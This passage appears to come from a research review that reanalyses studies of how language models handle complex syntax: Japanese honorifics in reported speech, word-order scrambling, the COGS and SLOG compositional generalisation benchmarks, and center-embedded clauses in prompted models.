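Sekizawa and Yanaka write in their abstract that the fine-tuned model generalised overall to complex sentences, except those with direct speech, but in their conclusion they write that the fine-tuned models failed on more complex structures, particularly direct speech. Neither description explains why the better model's lowest score was for indirect speech. Direct speech stands out mainly because it was the only structure on which the score fell when the training set grew, from 59 to 47 correct answers out of 160. That is a small change for items that share templates.

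They also propose a reason for the errors with direct speech. In their example, Takahashi, who does not use honorifics for Kimura, says, "Kimura is going home". The input has the respectful *okaerininaru* inside the quotation, and the model should have replaced it with the plain *kaeru* but left it unchanged. The respectful form would have been correct without the quotation marks, so they suggest that the model ignored the marks and treated the sentence as indirect speech.

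This can't be the main explanation. A model that treated all reported speech as indirect would do well on indirect speech, but this one got only 37 of 160 such items right. In the example, the model may simply have copied the wrong form, which was already in the input.

### What the scores imply when taken together

The five columns of scores overlap because one sentence can be both scrambled and quoted. The published item counts make it possible to separate some of the overlapping groups. The following calculation from those figures does not appear in the paper.

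Each of the 408 complex items has either center embedding (156 items) or scrambling (252 items), but not both. Of the same 408 items, 160 have indirect speech, 160 have direct speech, and the remaining 88 have no reported speech.

Multiplying each score by its number of items gives the number of correct answers. For the model with the larger training set:

Center embedding and scrambling: .326 × 156 + .452 × 252 ≈ 51 + 114 = 165

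Indirect and direct speech: .231 × 160 + .293 × 160 ≈ 37 + 47 = 84

The first line covers all complex items and the second only those with reported speech. The difference, 165 − 84 = 81, is the number of correct answers among the 88 items without reported speech. The same calculation works for the other two models:

| Model | Simple | Complex, no reported speech | Complex, with reported speech |
|---|---|---|---|
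| Fine-tuned on 117 problems | .89 | 39 of 88 (.44) | 72 of 320 (.23) |
| Fine-tuned on 273 problems | .99 | 81 of 88 (.92) | 84 of 320 (.26) |
| Prompted without examples | .21 | 19 of 88 (.22) | 43 of 320 (.13) |

The better model was therefore nearly as accurate on complex sentences without reported speech as on simple ones. Almost all of its errors were in sentences that reported somebody's words or thoughts. With the larger training set, correct answers more than doubled on the 88 items without reported speech, but rose only from 72 to 84 on the 320 items with it.

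The 88 items are probably plain scrambled sentences like "Yamamoto thanks Kimura", the only published complex example without reported speech. All the published center-embedded examples contain it. The counts are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. The model got only 51 center-embedded items right in total and only seven of the 88 wrong, so at most 58 of the 88 could be center-embedded.

If all 88 are scrambled, the published score of .452 for scrambling averages two very different results. The model got 81 of 88 plain scrambled sentences right (.92), but only 33 of the 164 that also contained reported speech (.20). All 156 center-embedded items contain reported speech, so their score of .326 does not isolate the effect of nesting. Among sentences with reported speech, the model did better when the reported clause was nested in the middle (.33) than when it came first (.20), which suggests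 that nesting was not the main obstacle.

Sentences with reported speech have two verbs, so the model has two chances to make a mistake, but that alone would lower its accuracy only slightly. If it got each verb right 99% of the time, as in simple sentences, it would get both right about 98% of the time (.99 × .99). For it to get both right only 26% of the time, its accuracy on each verb would have to be about 50%.

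The calculation does not show which verb the model got wrong. The model may have matched the outer verb ("thinks") with the wrong subject, which would be a syntactic error, or it may have based the form of the verb in the reported clause on the wrong person's relationships. Scoring the two verbs separately would help distinguish these errors.

The training data may also have affected the results. The fine-tuning sentences had only one clause, so none contained a quotation, and the model could have learned how quotation affects honorifics only from its original training. OpenAI had not disclosed how much of that original text was Japanese. A verb like "think" also fits a one-clause template less naturally than "meet" or "thank", so the model may have been trained on fewer examples of its respectful forms.

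### What the study leaves open

Sekizawa and Yanaka did not give the test to people. Native speakers might also make mistakes when a problem ranks three people and then quotes one of them, so it is hard to judge how bad .26 is without their scores. A score for copying the input unchanged would also have helped, since some sentences need no change. Both models they tested are versions of GPT-3, so the pattern may be specific to that model family.

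The number of simple templates is also unclear. The training sets contained three or seven problems from each template, and since 117 is 3 × 39 and 273 is 7 × 39, all 39 templates seem to have supplied training problems. The training problems were simple, so all 39 templates would have to be simple too. But the paper presents the 39 as the full set of simple and complex templates. If some complex templates were in the training data, the .92 on plain scrambling would be less impressive and the .26 on reported speech would be even worse. The 88 items may also come from only a few templates, in which case .92 is a better measure of performance on those patterns than on scrambling in general.

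In a follow-up, *Do Large Language Models Understand Japanese Honorifics Based on Contextual Information?*, Sekizawa and Yanaka (2024) tested several models, including the newer GPT-4, on conversion and on judging whether an honorific was acceptable. They used sentences from templates and more natural ones from an existing corpus of honorifics. In the conversion task, the models still did worse on complicated structures than on simple ones, so the difficulty was not limited to GPT-3.

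No comparable test of models from 2025 or 2026 appears to exist in Japanese, Korean or German. Recent studies of honorifics mostly test whether a model picks the right level of formality for the situation. *JaSocial* (Liu, Ishigaki and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework for judging whether Japanese honorifics suit the social setting. *KITE* (2025), a Korean test of following instructions, has 25 items about switching between honorific and informal speech. These abilities matter to users, but a model could have them and still honour the wrong person in a quotation.

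*KoBALT* (2025) comes closer, with 700 multiple-choice questions about Korean that linguists wrote for it. The best of 20 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, answered 61% correctly. *KoBALT-700*, the published question set, has 104 questions on agreement, some about honorifics, and 86 on embedded clauses. Only three are about scrambling, too few to measure how well models handle it.

Repeating the Japanese test on a large scale would require a reliable way to grade the answers. *LoCar* (2026), which evaluates assistants for cars, had language models judge whether Korean sentences were at the right speech level. The models had trouble telling closely related forms apart and agreed with human graders only 69% of the time. Agreement rose to 94% when a simple program also checked the sentence endings. Japanese verbs also mark honorifics, so a similar check could replace much of the grading by hand.

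### Scrambling in Korean and Greek

The recalculated .92 suggests that a model can learn to handle scrambling from very little practice on ordinary sentences. Evidence from other languages is harder to interpret. In *Does Incomplete Syntax Influence Korean Language Model?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) first measured how often word order varies in Korean, which marks subjects and objects with particles much as Japanese does. They found departures from the standard order in 12% of news headlines, 4.3% of sentences in a more literary style and 35% of online conversations. None of these departures made the meaning unclear. The conversational figure is far above the 1% given in the first section for one scrambled order in Japanese novels, although the Korean count includes every kind of reordering. Training data with a lot of chat may contain plenty of scrambling.

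They then rearranged test sentences in two ways. ChatGPT reordered some without changing their meaning, and human reviewers checked the results. A program shuffled the words of others at random. In one task, models had to decide whether a statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their accuracy, in percent, was as follows:

| Model | Standard order | Reordered, same meaning | Reordered, particles removed | Shuffled at random |
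|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean T5, base | 79.3 | 75.5 | 74.2 | 71.0 |
| Korean T5, large | 80.0 | 75.8 | 75.0 | 73.5 |
| Ko-GPT-Trinity | 72.4 | 67.6 | 65.3 | 54.1 |
| ChatGPT | 57.4 | 52.5 | 51.3 | 38.9 |

All four models lost four or five points of accuracy when the order changed but the meaning did not, and more when the words were in random order. Kim and colleagues conclude that the models reflect the flexibility of Korean. That is fair up to a point, but the models can't have been relying on the particles very much. When the order is unusual and the particles are gone, the grammar no longer shows who did what, yet accuracy fell by only another one or two points in the column without particles. The models may often not have needed the particles, because the meaning of the words was enough. In the paper's example, a butterfly drinks honey, and no one would take it the other way round.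 Either person could plausibly thank the other in "Yamamoto thanks Kimura", so family names are a good choice for the Japanese templates.

Some researchers use "scrambling" to mean random shuffling, and their results should not be grouped with these. In *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity*, Feldman, Barak and Peng (2026) hid one word in a sentence, shuffled all the words and had two older multilingual models guess the hidden one. Accuracy dropped almost to zero in every language, including German. But German scrambling moves whole phrases and keeps each article with its noun, while random shuffling can separate them, as in the paper's English example, which begins "yesterday the the scientist". Failure on such strings is therefore not evidence that a model cannot handle German word order.

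*Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically* (Zacharopoulos, Tsoukala and colleagues, 2026), the most recent study of real reordering, uses Greek templates much like the nurse-and-pilot pattern of the previous section. In the Greek version of "The nurse that the pilot thanked smiled", "thanked" can come before or after "the pilot" without changing the meaning, because the article before "pilot" shows who did the thanking.

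They looked at the numbers that three Greek-tuned models with eight billion parameters compute while processing each sentence, without giving the models a task. The models compute these numbers in 32 layers, each starting from the output of the one before. For every layer, the researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from a summary of the numbers whether the clause had the standard order. The probes were most accurate in the middle layers and fell towards chance in the last ones.

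Zacharopoulos and colleagues argue that a model's late layers convert unusual word order into the standard order, rather than just losing track of order once the model has worked out the meaning. They trained a probe on the last twelve layers and applied it to earlier ones, where it labelled 99.3% of the reordered sentences as standard. That figure is weak evidence on its own, because the probe gave the same label to 98.0% of the standard sentences. The probe's ranking of the sentences is better evidence. It tended to rate reordered sentences as more standard than the standard ones, whereas a loss of information would have left the ranking at chance. The features that signalled unusual order in earlier layers also signalled standard order from about layer 22 on.

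The researchers acknowledge that to confirm their interpretation, they would have to alter the late layers and observe the effect. They also cannot distinguish the standard order from one that is merely more frequent. The models never had to answer a question like "Who thanked the nurse?", so the results don't show whether they would have named the pilot equally often in both orders.

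## Keeping structures out of training: the COGS and SLOG tests

The Japanese honorific test left some doubt about which structures its training problems contained. This matters because a sentence goes beyond what a model has learned only if its structure was absent from training. COGS and SLOG, two English tests generated by grammars, specify in advance which structures appear in the training set and which are held out.

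Each test has two sets of test sentences. One has the same structures as the training set and shows whether a model has learned the task. The other, the generalisation set, contains combinations missing from training. A low score on the generalisation set is informative only if the same model does well on the first set, because otherwise the model may not have learned the notation.

### From a sentence to its logical form

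The task in both tests is to translate an English sentence into a logical form. SLOG's example "The dog that Max saw ran" shows what this involves. The notation numbers the words from zero, so "dog" is word 1, "saw" is word 4 and "ran" is word 5. The logical form has five parts:

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| \*dog(x₁) | There is a dog. The star stands for "the". |
| dog.nmod(x₁, x₄) | The clause with "saw" describes the dog. |
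| see.agent(x₄, Max) | Max did the seeing. |
| see.theme(x₄, x₁) | The dog was what Max saw. |
| run.agent(x₅, x₁) | The dog did the running. |

The dog has two roles here, one for each verb. A model that follows the nearest-noun rule would write run.agent(x₅, Max), because "Max" is closer to "ran" than "dog" is. An answer counts as correct only if every part is right, so this one mistake would make the whole answer wrong.

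### COGS: mostly new words in familiar structures

Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, built a training set of 24,155 examples, nearly all of them sentences paired with their logical forms. The generalisation set has 21 types of sentence, with 1,000 examples of each. Eighteen types are lexical. For instance, "hedgehog" is a subject in training, as in "A hedgehog ate the cake", and an object in the test, as in "The baby liked the hedgehog". Only three types are structural:

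| Structure | In training | In the test |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase describing a noun | On objects: "Noah ate the cake on the plate." | On subjects: "The cake on the table burned." |
| Nested phrases ("the ball in the bottle on the table") | Depths 0–2 | Depths 3–12 |
| Nested "that" clauses ("Emma said that Noah knew that the cat danced") | Depths 0–2 | Depths 3–12 |

The researchers trained three small neural networks from scratch, so the networks had no other source of English. On new sentences with familiar structures, they got 96–99% right. On the generalisation set, their average accuracy ranged from 16% to 35%, and almost all the correct answers were on the lexical types. No network got more than a few percent right on deeper nesting. A version of one network with five times as many parameters did no better overall. Accuracy rose when the researchers supplied 100 examples of each new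 word instead of one, but this remedy applies only to the lexical types.

These networks are now of historical interest, but the mix of 18 lexical and three structural types still affects how to read COGS scores. A model that gets every lexical item right and every structural item wrong scores

18 / 21 ≈ 86%

Yao and Koller (2022), in *Structural generalization is hard for sequence-to-sequence models*, found almost this pattern when they fine-tuned T5, a Google model that turns one text into another. The model got 97% of the lexical items right, but 0%, 0% and 9% on the three structural types. Its overall score was still 83%.

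### SLOG: seventeen new structures

Li and colleagues designed SLOG to correct this imbalance. All 17 of its types are structural, including three carried over from COGS. Its training set of 32,755 examples adds relative clauses and questions to the COGS material, but only in certain positions:

| What changes | Types | In training | In the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of nesting | 6 | Depths 0–2 and 4 | Depths 3 and 5–12 |
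| Position of a described noun | 4 | "Noah saw the cat that froze." | "The cat that froze smiled." |
| Position of the gap | 2 | "What did Emma see?" | "Who did Noah give the cake to?" |
| Kind of question | 5 | "What did the cat see?" | "What did the cat on a table see?" |

COGS tests depth only with sentences nested more deeply than any in training, and these are usually longer too. SLOG includes depth 3, which lies between depths seen in training, so sentence length can't explain a failure there.

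Li and colleagues fine-tuned T5 and the seven-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, a Meta model from 2023. They also trained AM-Parser, a specialised program for turning sentences into meanings. It labels each word with a small piece of meaning that has open places, such as one for whoever does the chasing, and then joins the pieces by fixed rules. All the models got over 99% of the familiar structures right. Their results on the held-out structures, in percent, were much lower:

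| Held-out structure | T5 | LLaMA | AM-Parser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested phrases, depth 3 | 93.1 | 98.9 | 100 |
| Nested phrases, depths 5–12 | 16.6 | 20.6 | 100 |
| Nested "that" clauses, depth 3 | 60.9 | 98.1 | 100 |
| Nested "that" clauses, depths 5–12 | 5.3 | 12.1 | 100 |
| Center embedding, depth 3 | 64.1 | 50.7 | 100 |
| Center embedding, depths 5–12 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 99.5 |
| All 17 types | 40.6 | 40.1 | 70.8 |

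Center embedding was the hardest kind of nesting for both general models. AM-Parser was nearly perfect on every kind, since a rule for joining two pieces works the same way at any depth. But it got no questions like "What did Ava say that the cat saw?" right, because the version used here cannot represent links that cross, and the link from "what" to "saw" crosses another one. A different version can represent them and got 36% of these questions right, though it did worse on most other types.

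### Verbs attached to the wrong noun

The errors of T5 and LLaMA were not random. In sentences like "A cat on the mat froze", they often made the mat the thing that froze. This is the nearest-noun rule from the first section, now applied to meaning instead of verb endings. Li and colleagues sorted the sentences in which "on the mat" describes a noun in an unfamiliar position, and accuracy depended heavily on whether "mat" separated a verb from one of its own nouns:

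| Example | Does "mat" come between? | T5 | LLaMA | AM-Parser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fish was given to a cat on the mat. | No | 97.5 | 98.2 | 93.6 |
| Emma gave a fish to a cat on the mat. | No | 50.5 | 75.5 | 100 |
| Emma gave a cat on the mat a fish. | Yes, between "gave" and "fish" | 9.7 | 36.3 | 77.9 |
| A cat on a mat ate a fish. | Yes, between "cat" and "ate" | 0.8 | 28.9 | 57.6 |

T5 did badly even on "Emma gave a fish to a cat on the mat", where "on the mat" doesn't separate the verb from its subject or objects. The most common error on such sentences was to attach "on the mat" to the fish instead of the cat. In training, phrases like "on the mat" describe only direct objects, which usually come right after the verb. The models had apparently learned to attach such phrases to whatever noun follows the verb, a rule that fits every training sentence.

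Relative clauses caused similar errors. Given "Emma gave a cat that slept a fish", the models typically treated "a fish" as the object of "slept", the verb next to it.

### Is the problem depth or length?

Deeply nested sentences are long, and their logical forms are longer still. The longest logical form in SLOG's training set has 229 tokens, and the longest in the test has 599. A model could fail on a deep sentence just because it had never written such a long logical form in training. In 90.3% of their errors on deeper nesting, Kim and Linzen's networks ended the logical form too early, which fits this explanation.

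Yao and Koller point out that T5 and a similar model, BART, got 0% of sentences like "The cake on the table burned" right, even though that sentence is no longer than the training sentence "Noah ate the cake on the plate". Length therefore can't be the only reason models fail on new structures. But this case puts a phrase in a new position without adding nesting, so it doesn't show why the models fail on deeply nested sentences.

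In *ReCOGS*, Wu, Manning and Potts (2023) joined existing training examples end to end, renumbered the words and added up to 3,072 of these longer sequences to the COGS training set. The additions were no more deeply nested than the original examples, but small networks trained on them did far better on deep sentences, surpassing all earlier published results for comparable models. Part of the reason is the notation, which numbers the words. If the highest word number in training is 47, the network has not been trained on the symbol for word 48 when it appears in the test.

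This largely establishes that unfamiliar length caused most of the failures on deeper nesting in COGS. The cause could be different for center embedding, because both kinds of nesting in COGS are right-branching.

SLOG does include center embedding, and Li and colleagues divided its deeper sentences by the length of the correct answer. Every general model scored 0 on answers longer than any in training, so those items say nothing about depth. For depths 5–12 with answers no longer than the training maximum, the scores were as follows:

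| Structure | T5 | LLaMA | AM-Parser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested phrases | 37.0 | 46.0 | 100 |
| Nested "that" clauses | 17.7 | 40.2 | 100 |
| Center embedding | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100 |

Depth evidently matters as well, especially for center embedding. But the cutoff depends on the single longest training answer, and answers of around 200 tokens may have been rare in training, so some of the remaining errors could still be due to length. Adding joined examples to SLOG's training set, as Wu and colleagues did for COGS, would be a good way to test this.

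The scores at depth 3 avoid this problem because the training set has longer sentences at depth 4. Li and colleagues also trained a small Transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, from scratch. Although it was trained on depths 2 and 4, it got none of the center-embedded sentences of depth 3 right, so it had not learned a rule that covered the depth in between.

### How much depends on the notation

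A model's logical form can have the right meaning but differ from the reference answer, because the parts of the formula can come in any order and the numbers are only labels. Li and colleagues therefore put the parts of each answer into a standard order and renumbered them before comparing it with the reference. This raised T5's overall score from 23.4% to 40.6%. On center embedding of depth 3, its score rose from 0% to 64.1%, so all the answers now counted as correct had previously been marked wrong because of their order or numbering.

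An even larger difference appeared when they repeated the experiment with the simpler notation described in the section on templates. It writes "A cat slept" as sleep(agent=cat), without any numbers. The English sentences and the held-out structures were the same:

| Held-out structure | T5, COGS notation | T5, simpler notation | LLaMA, COGS notation | LLaMA, simpler notation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
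| Subject with a phrase like "on the mat" | 0.8 | 73.2 | 28.9 | 93.4 |
| Center embedding, depth 3 | 64.1 | 99.8 | 50.7 | 99.8 |
| Center embedding, depths 5–12 | 0.0 | 7.8 | 0.0 | 9.4 |
| All 17 types | 40.6 | 72.7 | 40.1 | 71.3 |

Li and colleagues advise against using these scores as the main result, because the simpler notation cannot always distinguish one cat from another. Wu and colleagues go further and call its high scores partly illusory. They are right that the notation leaves out something important about meaning, but that does not explain why LLaMA could usually identify the cat, not the mat, as the subject of "froze" in the simpler notation and usually could not in the other. Much of the apparent failure to find the subject must have been difficulty writing the formula. Only deep center embedding remained nearly impossible in both notations.

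The simpler notation did not help everywhere. On questions like "What did Emma give to the cat?", T5's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 48.4%.

Wu and colleagues found one way the COGS notation misleads a model. Phrases like "on the plate" come late in the training sentences, so the nouns they describe always have fairly high numbers. But in "The cake on the table burned", "cake" is word 1. When they moved some objects and their phrases to the front of training sentences, giving these nouns low numbers, a small Transformer's score on subjects with such phrases rose from 0 to 18.6%.

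They reached 82.7% by adding sentences like "A leaf painting the spaceship froze" and using the same label in the formula for both kinds of description. However, the subject of that sentence already has a description, which nearly gives away the held-out structure, so the 18.6% is better evidence of the effect of the numbering alone. SLOG's training set also includes 100 standalone phrases like "the cat on the table" to break the link with high numbers, but T5 still got only 0.8% of the described subjects right.

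The test may also be unfair. Wu and colleagues note that many languages treat subjects and objects differently. A learner who has seen "on the plate" modify only objects might reasonably conclude that it can't modify subjects. This objection is weaker for T5 and LLaMA, which had already learned from ordinary English, than for networks trained from scratch.

Yao and Koller tried to rule out the notation as the cause by giving T5 and BART an easier task, listing each word's part of speech. Both models again scored 0 on sentences with described subjects. But a program that only looked up each word's most common part of speech got 92% right. The task evidently requires hardly any grammar, so failing it is poor evidence of a gap in grammatical knowledge. T5 was reproducing the kind of answer it had seen in training. For the nine words of "The baby on a tray in the house screamed", it listed eleven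 parts of speech, in an order that would suit a sentence with an object.

Yao and Koller had T5 answer questions in plain English about COGS sentences, and it did well. But all the models they tried had trouble with a harder set of questions in which the structure was ambiguous.

### Training a model to rearrange sentences

If a general model knows some grammar but fails to use it, suitable practice might help. In *Strengthening Structural Inductive Biases by Pre-training to Perform Syntactic Transformations*, Lindemann, Koller and Titov (2024) trained T5 on about 4.2 million exercises before fine-tuning it on SLOG. Each exercise gave T5 an ordinary sentence and instructions for changing it, such as reversing the order of a verb and its object. They used a parser's analysis of each sentence to produce the correct answer, but T5 did not see that analysis and had to work out for itself which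 words were the object.

With SLOG's simpler notation, the practice raised T5's average accuracy on the six nesting types from 71.1% to 79.8%. Accuracy on deep center embedding rose by 8 percentage points, and by 14 with a simplified set of exercises. The researchers found no center embedding of depth two or more in the practice sentences, so the skill seems to have carried over from simpler structures. But accuracy on the two types with a new gap position fell from 81.4% to 47.6%. The overall score rose only from 77.6% to 79.3%, a gain about as large as the variation between training runs.

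### A specialised parser at 90.7%

The best published SLOG score comes from another specialised parser. In *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization*, Wei (2026) labels each word with a category that specifies what the word combines with and on which side. The category of "ran" is S\NP, meaning it needs a noun phrase (NP) on its left to form a sentence (S). The category of "saw" is (S\NP)/NP, so it first needs a noun phrase on its right. In "Max saw Emma", "saw" combines with "Emma" to give S\NP, which then combines with "Max" to give S. By contrast, AM-Parser's rules do not distinguish left from right.

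Both parsers rely on an encoder, an existing language model that represents each word as a list of numbers reflecting its context. With the same encoder, BERT, Wei's parser scored 75.9% and AM-Parser 70.8%. With a stronger encoder, DeBERTa-v3-large, Wei's parser scored 90.7%, the highest of nine encoders. Some other large encoders gave scores of about 70%.

The 90.7% is not comparable to a language model's score because the parser learns only to label words. Wei wrote by hand the 26 categories and the 37 rules for combining them, and these cover all the structures in the test. The result shows that correct labels and suitable rules are enough to solve most of SLOG, but not that a general model could discover the rules.

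Unlike T5 and LLaMA, the parser did worse on nested "that" clauses than on center embedding. At depths 5–12, it got 99.3% of the center-embedded sentences right but only 64.8% of the nested "that" clauses. Its results on "that" clauses varied widely between training runs.

Wei argues that the new parser has an advantage over AM-Parser because it distinguishes left from right. With BERT, the new parser scores higher than AM-Parser on all five types in which a noun or gap changes position, by an average of 29.9 percentage points, but lower on all six nesting types, by an average of 31.9 points.

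These averages oversimplify the results. About two thirds of the total gain comes from one sentence type, relative clauses like "the cat that Emma gave a cake to", where AM-Parser scored 0 and Wei's parser 96.9%. Li and colleagues attribute that 0 to word labels that were rare in training, a cause with no obvious connection to direction. About 85% of the total loss comes from nested "that" clauses. Wei acknowledges that the parsers also differ in other ways and that direction can't be removed from the new one to measure its effect.

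### A score of 41.4% that was really 100% and 0%

*Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* (Wei, 2026) describes a parser that learns from the training data how to combine words. It scored 67.3% overall, slightly below AM-Parser, but it gave almost the same answers in each of ten training runs. This made it possible to look for a pattern in its errors.

On questions that contain a described noun, the parser scored 41.4%, which looks like partial mastery. Wei divided the 1,000 questions into ten smaller groups according to their grammar. The parser got everything right in six groups and everything wrong in the other four. The ten groups fall into three broader kinds:

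| Kind of question | Example | Number | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active, about the subject | Who cleaned a cake beside a car? | 164 | 164 |
| Passive | What was given to a cat on a mat? | 250 | 250 |
| Active, about an object | What did the cat on a table see? | 586 | 0 |

The 41.4% is therefore just the share of easy questions in the category. If the test had contained equal numbers of the three kinds, the same parser would have scored 67%.

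T5's 36.8% in this category also combines high and low scores. Li and colleagues found that the model got more than 80% right when the description was attached to a direct object, as in "Who ate a cake on the table?", and almost none when it was attached to the subject.

Wei's explanation of the zeros is less convincing than the count. It depends on a claim Wei makes in both papers, that SLOG's training data contains no relative clauses or questions. A parser trained on such data would never have seen a question in which a verb like "see" has no object after it. But Li and colleagues list "What did Emma see?" as a training sentence, along with other questions and relative clauses. Lindemann and colleagues also say the training data includes questions about subjects and objects. Wei writes that SLOG and COGS share a training set of 32,755 examples, but the COGS training set has 24,155.

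The parser's other scores suggest a different explanation. When a question asks about the object of a verb like "see", the only noun left for a phrase like "on a table" to describe is the subject. This parser got 0% on ordinary statements in which such a phrase describes the subject, a position that really was missing from the training sentences. It also got 0% on object questions with verbs like "give", even when they contained no such phrase, and the training questions use only simple transitive verbs. These two weaknesses could account for all 586 errors.

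Wei found the same all-or-nothing pattern in sentences with a relative clause on the subject. The parser got 47 of 1,000 sentences right (4.7%), all in four small groups. Wei attributes these successes to relative clauses that are inside a "that" clause and so do not describe the main subject. But in the published example, "The girl that the duck broke hoped that a cake was burned", the clause "that the duck broke" describes the girl, who is the main subject. The grouping may help predict errors, but its grammatical labels need checking.

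### Results for newer language models

The language models in these comparisons are old and small. The most recent COGS scores for general models come from *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (Fu and Liu, 2026). Fu and Liu fine-tuned two models from 2024, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, which got 81.1% and 82.1% right. They then trained the models further by having them write several answers to each problem and rewarding the correct ones. The best scores after this training were 83.9% and 83.2%.

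All four figures are below 86%, the score a model would get by solving every lexical item and no structural ones. The models could therefore have failed on every new structure, or they could have had moderate success on new structures and made a few more lexical errors. The gain from rewarding whole answers could also have come from either kind of item.

Researchers who want to prompt a large model without fine-tuning it can use COGS-QL, a version of COGS with simpler formulas. *Learning to Substitute Components for Compositional Generalization* (2025) explains that the simpler formulas put more emphasis on combining familiar parts.

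There appear to be no SLOG results for large general models from 2025 or 2026. The zeros on deep center embedding come from T5 and a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA, and current models may do much better. A high score from a large model would still be harder to interpret than one from a network trained from scratch, because the text the large model learned from may already have contained the structures that SLOG's designers left out of their training set.

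## Nested clauses at increasing depth: what prompted models do

The general models failed on deep center embedding in SLOG, but they had to answer in an unfamiliar notation. A prompted model can answer in plain English. The researcher shows it a nested sentence, asks who did what, and adds more clauses to see when the answers go wrong. People often misread such sentences too.

### How people read nested clauses

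"The mouse bit the cat that chased the dog that ran away" is easy to follow, but most readers lose track of "The dog that the cat that the mouse bit chased ran away", which describes roughly the same events. Both examples come from *The language faculty that wasn't*, which cites a long series of experiments on sentences with two center-embedded clauses. People read these sentences aloud with the intonation of a word list, had trouble memorising or paraphrasing them, and judged them ungrammatical, and training helped only a little.

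A single nested clause causes much less trouble. In a small survey by Hardt, nine people answered 89% of questions correctly at depth one, 61% at depth two and 53% at depth three. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025) reports much lower accuracy. Participants saw sentences like "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat", one word every half second, and then answered questions like "Who did the student like?" Only 32.3% of their answers were right. Time pressure probably explains part of the difference, because participants couldn't look back at earlier words and answers that took more than five seconds counted as wrong.

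Readers may also fail to notice a missing verb. Hardt gives the example "The patient who the nurse who the clinic had hired met Jack". The clinic hired the nurse and the patient met Jack, but there is no verb for what the nurse did. The complete version has "admitted" before "met". Frank and Ernst (2018), in *Judgements about double-embedded relative clauses differ between languages*, review experiments in which people found sentences without the middle verb no worse than complete ones, and sometimes better.

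The usual explanation of this missing-verb illusion is forgetting. Three subjects in a row should lead the reader to expect three verbs, but according to *The missing-VP effect in readers of English as a second language*, the reader can't hold all three expectations in memory and forgets the middle one. Häussler and Bader (2015), in *An interference account of the missing-VP effect*, suggest instead that the reader confuses similar clauses in memory and attaches a verb to a clause further out than the one it belongs to. Predictability also matters. The experiments in *A resource-rational model of human processing of recursive linguistic structure* show that a long-distance link is easier to process when the earlier words make the structure likely.

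### The dispute over the inner verb

In "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are", the outer verb "are" must agree with "keys", and the inner verb "holds" must agree with "man". Researchers have argued for several years over whether language models fail on the inner verb where people succeed.

The argument began with Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*. They studied an Italian model of the kind that preceded Transformers. Removing two of its 1,300 units made it fail on plural subjects that were separated from their verbs. They reasoned that such a small mechanism could track only one distant subject at a time, and that the outer subject would occupy it. As they predicted, when the inner verb was also separated from its subject, the model usually gave that verb the number of the outer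 subject.

They then tested 61 Italian students on the same kinds of sentence. Each student judged 540 sentences over two sessions, with 40 practice sentences at the start of each session and feedback after every answer. On the hardest inner verbs, the students did better than chance, but only marginally (p = 0.028).

Even that small advantage is uncertain. The researchers measured how often the students missed an agreement error and treated 50% as chance. But a third of the sentences had agreement errors, and another third seem to have had errors of other kinds. A student who guessed "incorrect" two thirds of the time would have caught two thirds of the agreement errors without understanding the sentences.

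In *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2022) repeated the test on Transformers, including four sizes of OpenAI's GPT-2. For each verb, they checked whether the model gave the correct form a higher probability than the incorrect one. When the inner verb came right after its subject, as in "The keys that the man holds are", the largest GPT-2 made almost no errors on either verb. Adding "near the cabinet" after "man" made all four models much worse on the inner verb, though they stayed above chance on the outer verb, which is further from its subject.

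Lappin's summary of this result as a drop below chance on the long sentences is too broad for GPT-2, which fell below chance only when a singular inner subject stood between two plural nouns, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds". The models tended to rank "hold" above "holds" in such sentences. They could have been matching the verb to the nearest noun or to the outer subject, since both are plural. Two models of another type, which use the words on both sides of the verb, also fell below chance in the reverse case, with a plural inner subject between two singular nouns.

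Lakretz and colleagues concluded that syntactic processing in Transformers is brittle compared with that of people. But the Italian students who provided the human results had practised, while the models had received no examples or instructions. Lampinen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, objected to this mismatch and tested two sizes of the company's Chinchilla model with example sentences in the prompt.

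According to Lappin, with two examples the smaller model (7 billion parameters) did at least as well as people, and better on the more complex sentences. The larger model (70 billion) beat people on almost every structure, and eight examples improved both models. Lampinen also reanalysed the data on the students. Millière (2024) reports in *Language Models as Models of Language* that the students seem to have performed near chance the first few times they met a difficult structure, even after the practice session.

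Lampinen's results show that a Transformer can handle this kind of nesting. The earlier finding still stands, because without examples even GPT-3, which is much larger than GPT-2, did no better than chance on the hard condition. But the students also needed experience with the task, so the evidence no longer supports a basic difference between people and Transformers here.

*Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) proposes a similar test at greater depths. A model would read "The report that the senators that the journalist interviewed criticised" and choose between "was" and "were". The paper proposes making each noun singular in some sentences and plural in others, which is essential because the nearest-noun rule also gives "was" in this example. The test should also include the inner verbs, since the first-noun rule gives the correct form for every outer verb.

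### Who saw whom, at four depths

Hardt tested models' understanding of nested sentences by asking questions about them. A typical item of depth two is "The teacher the student the driver saw hit is happy", followed by "Who saw who?" The correct answer is "the driver saw the student", and only an exact match counts. The template uses seven nouns and five transitive verbs, and each setting has 200 sentences.

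The test covered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3. Newer models have since replaced all four. For questions about the innermost clause, the proportions of correct answers were as follows:

| Model | Examples in the prompt | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 | 1.000 | .500 | .385 | .195 |
| GPT-4 | 5 | 1.000 | 1.000 | .900 | .845 |
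| GPT-3.5 | 0 | .545 | .355 | .110 | .045 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5 | 1.000 | .885 | .580 | .315 |
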